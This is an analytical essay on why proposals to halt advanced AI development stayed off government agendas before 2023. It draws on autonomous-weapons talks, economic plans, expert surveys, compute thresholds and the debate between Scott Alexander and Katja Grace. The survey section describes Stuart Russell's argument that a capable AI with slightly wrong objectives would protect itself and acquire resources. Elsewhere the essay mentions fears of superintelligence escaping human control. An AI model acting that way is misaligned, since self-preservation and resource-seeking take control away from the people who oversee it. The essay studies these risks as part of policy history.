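
Giving up autonomous weapons would have deprived the leading military powers of important capabilities. Software can react faster than a person, and a drone that needs no operator can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link or when it is too deep underwater to receive a signal. The United States, Russia and Israel all resisted a ban in the CCW talks. In April 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

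The fullest statement of the American case came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018 and which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. Its final report appeared in March 2021. In a chapter on weapons, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives three reasons against a global ban:

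1. States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and a definition that was clear enough might also cover weapons that American forces already had.
2. Nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside other countries' weapons, which no state was likely to allow.
3. Promises from Russia or China would probably be "empty ones", so a ban would mainly restrain the United States and other countries that obey the law.

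Like Schmitt and Thurnher, the commission also thought that such weapons might spare civilians, a benefit that a ban would give up.

In terms of the inequality, the second and third reasons are claims that q is low, and the first is partly a claim that V is high. But the commission applied its standards unevenly. It also recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. The commission conceded that nobody could verify these promises either, but thought they could still make a crisis less dangerous. The United States would have lost nothing by the declaration, because this was already its policy. The commission therefore seems to have tolerated uncertainty about America's rivals only when restraint required no sacrifice from the United States.

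The major powers were still resisting a binding agreement in November 2026, when the CCW's members met in Geneva for a review conference. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of that year. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control. The proposal failed, and early on 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

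The new mandate's wording is a modest advance. Under the previous mandate, reprinted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), a group of government experts was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument". The experts can now develop the instrument itself and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

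A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members could block the rest. According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), Russia, the United States and Israel were the main obstacles and objected chiefly to a binding result. Many of the states that wanted binding rules had no advanced autonomous weapons to give up and would have been safer if others had given up theirs.

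A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore require major sacrifices from the states with the power to block it, which helps explain why the talks have produced no treaty. Still, a ban has been on the agenda since 2014, and those states kept attending the talks.

### AI in economic plans

Before 2023, governments expected AI to make their countries richer as well as stronger. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set targets for that year of more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) for the core AI industry and ten times as much for related industries. Also in 2017, the accounting firm PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Such forecasts were little better than guesses, but officials quoted them widely.

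The United States put less emphasis on planning and more on limiting regulation. In November 2020 the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and warned them against a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. A few months later, NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* called for the government to invest substantially more in AI, for both security and prosperity. Private investment worldwide more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

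An official who proposed to halt AI would have been opposing all of this. But most of the money and forecasts concerned AI in general, such as software that recommends products, reads medical scans or steers cars. A halt that covered only the most capable systems would have cost much less. Those systems earned very little before 2023, so governments would mainly have been giving up possible future earnings. Press reports put the 2022 revenue of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT that November, below $30 million.

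By 2026 a halt would have cost far more. Private investment in AI in the United States had reached about $109 billion in 2024, more than the worldwide total in 2021. Roussel and colleagues describe critics of a moratorium who point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. These critics argue that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone.

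The losses from restraint may keep growing. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI, what they would lose by restraining it becomes more visible, even if the dangers of continuing are greater. Investors build data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and AI companies gain money and influence that they can use to oppose restrictions. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thinks this dependence would be difficult to reverse. He adds, however, that people who lose their jobs to AI may come to favour restraint.

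What people would lose in a halt depends largely on what it covers. Under the scheme that Barnett discusses, governments would forbid training runs above a certain size but let people keep using existing systems that were not catastrophically dangerous. A company that used AI to answer its customers could keep doing so and would lose only future improvements. If governments could not trust their monitoring of the chips, they might have to switch the chips off, and people would also lose everything they already used AI for. An earlier halt would therefore do less harm, because fewer people would depend on AI and governments would be less likely to have to switch off the chips.

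The timing counts against the claim that cost kept a general halt off the agenda. In 2015 a halt to work on the most capable systems would have affected a few laboratories and almost no customers, yet no legislature seems to have considered one. The idea reached official bodies in 2023, when ChatGPT already had many millions of users and investors were putting more money into such systems than ever. A halt would have cost more by then, so something else must have outweighed the added cost, most likely that people took the danger more seriously.

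## Speculative harm and the lack of a definable thing to halt

Officials and experts who considered general AI before 2023 objected to any attempt to restrain it because the harm was speculative and because "AI" was too vague a term to identify what should be stopped. People often treated these objections as one, but either can be true without the other. For example, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth was speculative, but the plaintiffs wanted to stop a specific machine. Stress at work, on the other hand, certainly harms people, even though no law could simply ban it.

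### The White House assessment of 2016

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. As an example of how badly earlier predictions had gone, it cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade. It took forty years. The Council acknowledged the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control and even cause extinction, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

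Its argument has three steps:

1. If the fears are justified, the best policy for now is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and to pay for research on more capable systems and how to manage them.
2. If the fears are not justified, the best policy for now is almost exactly the same.
3. The government therefore does not need to decide yet whether they are justified.

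The first step fails if some useful measure takes a long time to prepare. Suppose governments needed ten years to negotiate a halt and set up inspections, but got only five years' warning of general AI. They would have to start five years before the warning came. That work would be wasted if the fears proved groundless, so the best policy would depend from the beginning on whether the fears were justified. Ten years is a reasonable guess, since Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958 and the resulting treaty took effect in 1970.

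The Council could have replied that general AI was far enough away to leave time for both the warning and the preparation. President Obama said something like this to Wired that autumn, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. Obama thought that if general AI was three or five decades away, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming. But the Council had also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, only 24 years away.

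It was also unclear whether anyone would recognise the warning. Researchers told the White House to watch for a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, or a single method that could replace several specialised ones. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, less than four years after the Council's report, arguably gave an early sign of both. It could translate, summarise and write simple programs without separate training for each task.

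### What the associations and companies told the White House

The White House asked the public for information about AI in June 2016 and received 161 replies. MIRI published extracts on safety and the long term from these replies. The extracts are therefore not a representative sample, but they include comments from several large organisations.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, said that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It asked the government not to curtail research over "false perceptions of threat and potential dystopian futures". But in the same reply, it suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger.

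The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive, and blamed journalists and celebrities for frightening the public. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI assumed that machines could become sentient. But as MIRI explained in its submission, the people who held those fears worried that a system might pursue its programmed goals too well, which requires no sentience.

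Boeing, the aircraft and weapons manufacturer, was more alarmed than the researchers. In its reply, it called the benefits of general AI "dubious" and the consequences "ominous", while insisting that nobody should impede narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). But it asked only for long-term discussion of the ethics. None of the extracts contains a request for a halt, and MIRI itself advised against broad regulation.

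### How speculative the experts thought it was

The researchers' association was probably right that few of its members expected superintelligence soon. But many AI researchers did not dismiss the danger when surveyed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent.

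AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Grace helped to run, repeated the question that summer. The organisers wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Participants had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5 percent, while the mean rose from 9 to 14 percent. About 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 10 percent chance, and 25 percent gave it no chance.

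These numbers may be unreliable. Only 17 percent of the researchers replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the organisers tried to prevent this by leaving AI risk out of the invitation and usually offering payment. The answers also depended on the wording. One group gave a median of 5 percent to AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10 percent to the same disaster happening because people could not control AI, which can't be more probable because it is only one of the ways the disaster could happen. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2 percent from a 2019 survey with somewhat different questions.

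Expertise in building AI may not help much in forecasting its effects on humanity, so all of these figures are guesses. They still show that people in the field, not just science fiction writers, shared the worry from at least 2016.

Many researchers, like the White House, thought the danger was real but could wait, which helps explain why this support had so little effect. In the 2022 survey, researchers read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system with slightly wrong objectives would protect itself and acquire resources, with bad results for people. Some 58 percent considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But only 27 percent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, while 40 percent thought it less valuable.

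Expert opinion does not seem to have caused the political change of 2023 either. In that year's survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance was 10 percentage points lower than the year before. The later survey drew on more conferences, so the fall may mean little, but the results show no sign of a surge in alarm among researchers.

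### How other futuristic harms reached the agenda

Diplomats in the 1970s classed blinding lasers as future weapons, and critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons called its subject science fiction. Both objections weakened once people could point to a machine that already did much of what campaigners feared. Portable laser weapons existed by 1995. When the campaign against autonomous weapons began, American warships had for about thirty years carried guns that could shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a South Korean company had built a sentry robot that could detect intruders and fire at them.

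Governments also had plans for autonomous weapons. In November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban, the US Defense Department issued a directive on how its forces could develop and use them. Having such a policy made it hard for the government to dismiss the weapons as imaginary. The National Science and Technology Council set superintelligence aside but took autonomous weapons seriously in the same document, noting that the United States had built autonomy into some weapons for decades and that federal agencies were working on a common policy.

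In 2016, no existing system was a clear precursor to general AI in the way that a ship's automatic gun was to a killer robot. A program had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go that March, but it could do nothing else. The Council wrote that decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little headway. An official who accepted this could not see how a Go program would lead to a machine that took over the world.

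A proposal could survive even if the harm it addressed lay in the future. Its chances depended more on whether an existing machine or experiment resembled the one people feared. The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 fits this pattern, because biologists could already do the experiments they agreed to postpone. The timing of the debate about general AI fits it too. After November 2022 anyone with an internet connection could talk to ChatGPT, and many people who did found it easier to imagine a more capable successor.

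### Why a panel of experts opposed regulating AI in general

The complaint about definitions appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), published a month before the White House report. It was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project hosted by Stanford University that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The seventeen panel members found no sign that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and agreed that attempts "to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided".

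The panel's two reasons were that AI has no clear definition, because it is not any one thing, and that its risks differ greatly between domains. A self-driving car might hit a pedestrian, for example, while a program that assesses loans might discriminate by race. The panel preferred to leave AI in medical devices to the medical device regulator and AI in drones to the aviation regulator. It also warned that fear of AI might drive development underground, as Kurzweil had warned about nanotechnology.

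AI is hard to define. AI100's *Defining AI* places a pocket calculator and a human brain on the same spectrum of intelligence, differing in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. A law against "AI" would therefore need to specify where on that spectrum the prohibition started. The popular meaning of the word also changes, because people stop calling a technology AI once they get used to it, which researchers call the "AI effect".

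The panel's point about domains is a weaker argument against a general halt because it depends on the danger coming from the use, as it does with cars and loans. People who feared general AI thought a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous whatever its owner wanted it for, and no regulator of cars or medical devices would have been responsible for preventing that.

The lack of a definition is a stronger objection, but it applies to the research leading to general AI rather than to general AI itself. Opponents of general AI did not want to ban all computing, and the White House report contained a serviceable definition of general AI. In 2016, however, nobody could define the work that would lead to such a system. A researcher improving image recognition could not have known whether she was breaking a law against developing general AI. Joy's proposal had not defined that work either.

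### Telling uses apart and inspecting them

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why states can agree to limit some technologies and not others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses. An agreement to limit the military uses needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn other secrets. How hard this is depends on two features of the technology.

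- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It is high if the two look different, come from different factories and sit in different places, and if converting one into the other is slow.
- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is high if the technology is cheap and has many uses, so that inspectors who come to look at one thing will see a great deal else.

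Vaynman and Volpe apply these measures to 24 military technologies, several of which changed category over time.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various forms of monitoring | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and lasers: agreements that rely on each state's own intelligence | Space technology since 1970, cyber weapons, recent drones: talks but no agreement |

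They call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban weapons against satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might expose sensitive information about other American space systems.

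Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and a state that let foreigners read the code might reveal the workings of many of its other weapons and products. This is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They also left out technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve weapons, and AI may be one of these.

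The theory covers agreements that permit civilian uses, whereas a general halt would forbid both civilian and military development. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden AI from permitted AI, rather than military from civilian, and might still see secrets while doing so. This makes a general halt easier to check in one respect than a ban on military AI, but only because countries would have to give up much more.

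States still discussed limits on technologies in the dead zone. The superpowers, for example, held three rounds of talks about anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe's variables may help explain why states would not have agreed to halt AI, but not why they never discussed it.

### Drawing a line with computing power

From 2023, people who wanted limits on advanced AI had two ways to specify which systems they meant. One was to name a model, as the Future of Life Institute did when its open letter asked for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4. This was easy to understand but hard to apply, because "powerful" has no unit and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. The second, which legislators preferred, was to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

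Anyone who knows the size of a language model can estimate this figure. The model learns by predicting text, which it receives in pieces called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. So:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

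The final version of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations used in training. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this figure poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model is not dangerous, and the Commission may add dangerous models below the threshold. The Act does not forbid training above the threshold, but a law imposing a halt could use the same kind of figure as a ceiling.

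A threshold of this kind avoids the question of what intelligence is. A developer can calculate the total number of operations before training starts, and a large total is difficult to hide. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need about 29 days to reach the European figure. They would also need a large building and as much electricity as a small town.

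The threshold is a poor measure of danger, however. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Applying the formula above to DeepSeek's own figures shows that training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which the formula does not count. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch many more developers with much smaller data centres.

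Computing power was also a worse guide to what to restrict in 2016 than it later became. When OpenAI charted the computation used to train well-known AI systems in 2018, a program that played Go had used the most. A limit on computation set at the time would have restricted that program first, although nobody feared it. Such a limit made more sense after 2020, when researchers at OpenAI showed that language models improved predictably with more computation. The complaint that there was nothing definite to stop was therefore fair when the AI100 panel made it, but much weaker by 2021 or 2022.

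Governments could begin discussing restrictions on AI and negotiate the definitions afterwards. In 2016, states were discussing autonomous weapons without having agreed on what they were. The Pentagon's directive covered any weapon that could select and attack targets by itself, whereas Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. Delegates to the CCW spent much of their time on this disagreement, and governments that did not want a ban used it as an argument for delay. The European Commission likewise proposed the AI Act in 2021 with a definition of AI that lawmakers later replaced.

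### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that underlies both complaints. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

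The dilemma applies well to general AI. In 2016, when a halt would have caused little disruption, its supporters could not point to a dangerous system or say exactly what work should stop. By 2023 they could do both much better, but a halt would have caused far more disruption.

Controlling a technology after it is widely used is hard but not impossible. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although refrigerators and spray cans had used them for decades. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and the damage was still slight enough to repair. Some people who feared general AI doubted that they would get a similar chance to act late, because the first clear evidence of harm might be an irreversible catastrophe.

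Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, and advised people to keep a new technology easy to change so that they could correct mistakes as they found them. For AI, this might have meant keeping a register of who owned large numbers of specialised chips and giving a regulator the legal power to stop a training run, while letting research continue. Neither measure would have required the government to decide whether the fears were justified. But a government certain they were groundless would have had little reason to adopt either, so the two cases the White House considered in 2016 called for somewhat different policies.

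## Who asked for bans, and why few asked for a general halt

Official bodies mostly consider proposals that others bring to them. In disarmament, these tend to come from campaigning organisations, which hear about far more causes than they can take on. If no respected organisation adopts a proposal, diplomats and legislators may never have to decide whether it is too speculative, too vague or too expensive. According to the rival explanation, this happened to the idea of a general halt before 2023.

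### Carpenter's account of gatekeepers

The political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why campaigners had won bans on some weapons but ignored at least as many comparable ones. Earlier scholars had tended to credit the choice to governments or to whoever first raised an issue. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) argues that the best-connected organisations in a field have an important influence on which issues campaigners take up. For weapons, these organisations are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Smaller organisations tend to join in when either of them commits staff and money to an issue, but an issue that both decline usually makes little progress.

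A serious harm is not enough to get a gatekeeper's attention. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why campaigners chose autonomous weapons over depleted uranium ammunition. Autonomous weapons did not yet exist and the public had barely heard of them, while depleted uranium ammunition is said to have damaged the health of thousands of people in war zones.

Gatekeepers do care about the features of an issue. Carpenter and three colleagues held focus groups with people who worked for such organisations and asked how they chose causes. Participants mentioned five kinds of consideration, but when they judged particular causes, they most consistently brought up the features of the issue and the relations between organisations. The researchers think these relations also affect how people see the features. If so, the usual explanation and its rival are hard to separate,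 because whether a danger seems speculative may depend partly on who is warning about it.

### How autonomous weapons found a sponsor

In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who had never worked as a campaigner, began asking governments for a global code of conduct on autonomous weapons. In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Both gatekeepers at first rejected the issue as "too science-fiction". Richard Moyes, who had campaigned against cluster bombs, had been interested in a ban since 2008 but found little support in his own organisation. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, in spring 2011 there was still no campaigning organisation with autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

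That September the president of the ICRC, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed the legal problems of such weapons in a speech. In October they appeared in a planning memo that Human Rights Watch staff passed around for about a year without much urgency. In March 2012, Article 36, a small organisation that Moyes had co-founded, became the first to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch started work on a report soon afterwards. On 17 November it met with six other organisations in New York, where they agreed to form a coalition, and two days later it published the report. The coalition launched its campaign in London the following April.

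In November 2013 the CCW's members agreed unanimously to hold talks the following May. Any one of them could have blocked the talks, as Carpenter pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva, but even Russia and the United States agreed to them.

The weapons had hardly changed since 2009. They still had no known victims, and the legal arguments against them were the same, but experienced campaigners with access to diplomats were now making those arguments. This is good evidence that a sponsor can matter more than the features of the issue. However, it is only one case, and American drone strikes had meanwhile made killing by remote control much more familiar.

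Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who explain the campaign through the careers of professional campaigners, doubt that the gatekeepers led it. Kellenberger had said that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties, and Human Rights Watch acted only after Article 36 had. They think Human Rights Watch joined partly to avoid losing control of the issue. But Article 36's appeal had not produced a coalition in the eight months before the New York meeting, so Human Rights Watch's support probably made a difference even if the idea came from elsewhere.

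The new sponsors also influenced what the campaign asked for. On Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's account, Sharkey's committee had wanted regulation, which would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy. Human Rights Watch and its partners knew how to campaign for bans on humanitarian grounds, because they had done so with landmines and cluster bombs. "We don't do arms control," said Mary Wareham, who coordinated the new campaign. (Carpenter writes that the academics had wanted a ban all along.)

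### What people who feared general AI asked for

Some people who feared general AI were famous enough to get a hearing. By 2015 Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had publicly expressed concern. In 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and that they should regulate it before it was too late. But the organisations devoted to the problem mostly asked for research.

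The oldest of them, MIRI, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the institute first aimed to build a safe superintelligence itself, although its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky already thought the first such system might gain nearly absolute power over the physical world.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture applies only if these efforts continue, which they would not under a successful general halt, so it does not prove that a halt would be futile. It also sets no timescale, so it allows for a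 delay of decades. Bostrom described the common argument that cutting research funds is pointless because somebody else will do the work, though Grace reads him as rejecting it. He favoured slowing dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, was more explicit. It described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. Its undated page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* states that the best way to win is "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter", by supporting safety research. The page compares a modest investment in this research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the Institute's president, expressed the same view in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016). He warned that humanity could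 go extinct if it lost the race. He wanted wisdom to "progress faster" but did not suggest that AI should progress more slowly.

The same Institute supported a narrow ban. In July 2015 it helped organise a letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 signatures from researchers the day after the announcement.

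The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives a reason for a ban that would have counted against a general halt. It states that most AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" with weapons, since this might provoke a public backlash that deprives society of AI's benefits. It compares them to the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. These researchers saw giving up one use of AI as a way to protect the rest. They could also sign without giving up their own work, which few could have done if the letter had asked for a general halt.

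The people who feared general AI, many of them researchers and philosophers, asked for research. Like the campaigners against autonomous weapons, they asked for what they knew how to provide.

### Alexander's reasons and Grace's replies

In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain why people who feared AI did not oppose the companies building it, which he said was the question about AI that readers asked him most. His Astral Codex Ten post, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, takes its title from an analogy in which oil companies and environmental activists all go to the same parties. He pointed out that people worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, and had gone to work for them.

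Alexander gave three main reasons for not turning against the companies, and Grace replied to each that December.

A campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt the ones that respond to shame, and they could then lose the race to less careful developers. Alexander imagined that OpenAI might reach superintelligence in 2040, but that if the more careful companies slowed down, Facebook might get there first, in 2044. If American law held Facebook back too, China might get there in 2048.

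Grace replied that a race makes sense only if the prize is worth having. In one of her models, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Each player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows one player's average result.

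| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do the same. With these stakes, if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, building is better whatever the other player does. If it is above 90 percent, holding back is better whatever the other player does.

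Surveyed AI researchers typically put the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, low enough that players in this model would race. But in the model, the end of the world is no worse than losing to a rival, and Grace warned that she had made up the numbers. If the risk is 5 percent, a player should hold back when the other does as long as destruction counts as a loss of more than 170 units, or 17 times the prize. Many people would consider extinction at least that bad. Grace's argument therefore shows that a race is not inevitable, but not that governments would trust each other enough to avoid one.

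Alexander's example of OpenAI and Facebook is also an argument against shaming particular companies, which is different from a halt covering all of them. He was open to regulation that slowed down everyone in the United States, but saw China as the biggest problem with it.

Alexander thought an agreement with China was possible but very hard to reach. When he said this to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than making a superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

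Grace made a similar comparison, complaining that people who met enormous technical problems with enthusiasm gave up at the first political one. She also thought they had too narrow an idea of coordination, which can happen without a formal agreement. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, for example, although no treaty forbids it. Countries had held back human cloning without much explicit agreement, and she thought they might separately restrict AI for similar reasons if they came to see it as dangerous. This is plausible if the danger is as obvious as that of eating sand, another of her examples. It is less persuasive when experts dispute the danger, because a single government that disagreed could go ahead.

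Friendly AI companies employed safety researchers, paid them well and gave them access to the latest models. Alexander feared that calling for a halt would alienate these companies and put all of this at risk. He also worried that AI researchers, from whom the safety field recruited, would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Grace denied that asking for caution would betray anyone, since AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either and many of them take the danger seriously. If people really feared retaliation from companies, she thought they should say so. She argued more convincingly that others could ask, even if safety researchers had good reason to keep quiet. Trade unions, churches and members of parliament had no alliance with AI researchers to protect. But most of them had probably never heard the argument for a halt from anyone they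 trusted, and the safety researchers best placed to explain it were keeping quiet.

Human Rights Watch, by contrast, could demand a ban without putting its own work at risk, because it did not recruit its staff from arms manufacturers or need their permission to study weapons.

### Did silence make a halt unthinkable?

Advocates may have kept quiet because they expected officials to refuse. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought that regulation to slow research on general AI would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technological progress. He added that AI researchers would come to see advocates of such regulation as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Advocates had some reason to expect refusal, since the White House had set superintelligence aside as a policy concern in 2016 and no established organisation had taken up Bill Joy's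 2000 call for relinquishment.

Hardly anyone since Joy had tested whether governments would consider a general halt. Experienced campaigners had also been wrong about a similar question. They at first found autonomous weapons too much like science fiction, yet states agreed to discuss them within a year of Human Rights Watch's report. People who had never lobbied a government were probably no better at judging what officials would consider.

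A proposal can also become less thinkable when few people make it, because others assume there are no good reasons for it and are less likely to propose it themselves. In 2016, for example, MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation. An official who read its reply could reasonably have concluded that even the people most afraid of AI saw no need for a halt. Grace describes something similar when she agrees that there seems to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She also found that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them, although she was talking mostly to people who already shared her fears.

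A simpler possibility is that many of them did not want a halt. Grace mentions people who hoped that advanced AI would let their own generation live much longer, and others who enjoyed the intellectual challenge or disliked sounding like Luddites. The Future of Life Institute thought that superintelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. People with such hopes might not have asked for a halt even if legislatures had been willing to listen. Others expected to want a pause later. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had said that it might be best to pause as his field came close to superintelligence. He was thinking of a decision that scientists would make at that point, so legislatures had no proposal to consider.

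The Future of Life Institute later changed its mind and published its pause letter in March 2023. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposes developing any AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity. Members of the European Parliament responded to the letter within weeks, which suggests that asking for a pause made a difference. But ChatGPT had appeared four months before the letter, so officials might have been much less interested if the Institute had asked in 2015.

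### Public opinion before 2023

The surveys do not show that voters clearly rejected a halt, mainly because pollsters seldom asked about one. They asked whether people supported developing AI, but someone can favour AI in general and still want to pause the most capable systems. Clear rejection would have given advocates a good reason not to propose a halt.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. According to *Support for AI Development* (2024), 41 percent of respondents supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it, and 37 percent took neither side. If the sample was representative, more than 50 million American adults opposed developing AI at a time when no major organisation was asking for a halt.

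Later surveys had similar results. *Support for AI Development* reports a survey that asked Americans a similar question nearly every week between 2020 and 2022, with answers from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The average never fell below the midpoint in 82 weeks. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found strong support for developing and using AI responsibly. In a British survey that Grace cites, only two of eight common visions of AI's effects caused more excitement than concern. The respondents also felt that they had no control over how AI developed.

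In Zhang and Dafoe's survey of Americans, 82 percent agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Only 26 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41 percent for technology companies. Politicians could have cited these results to argue either for strict rules or against letting the government decide.

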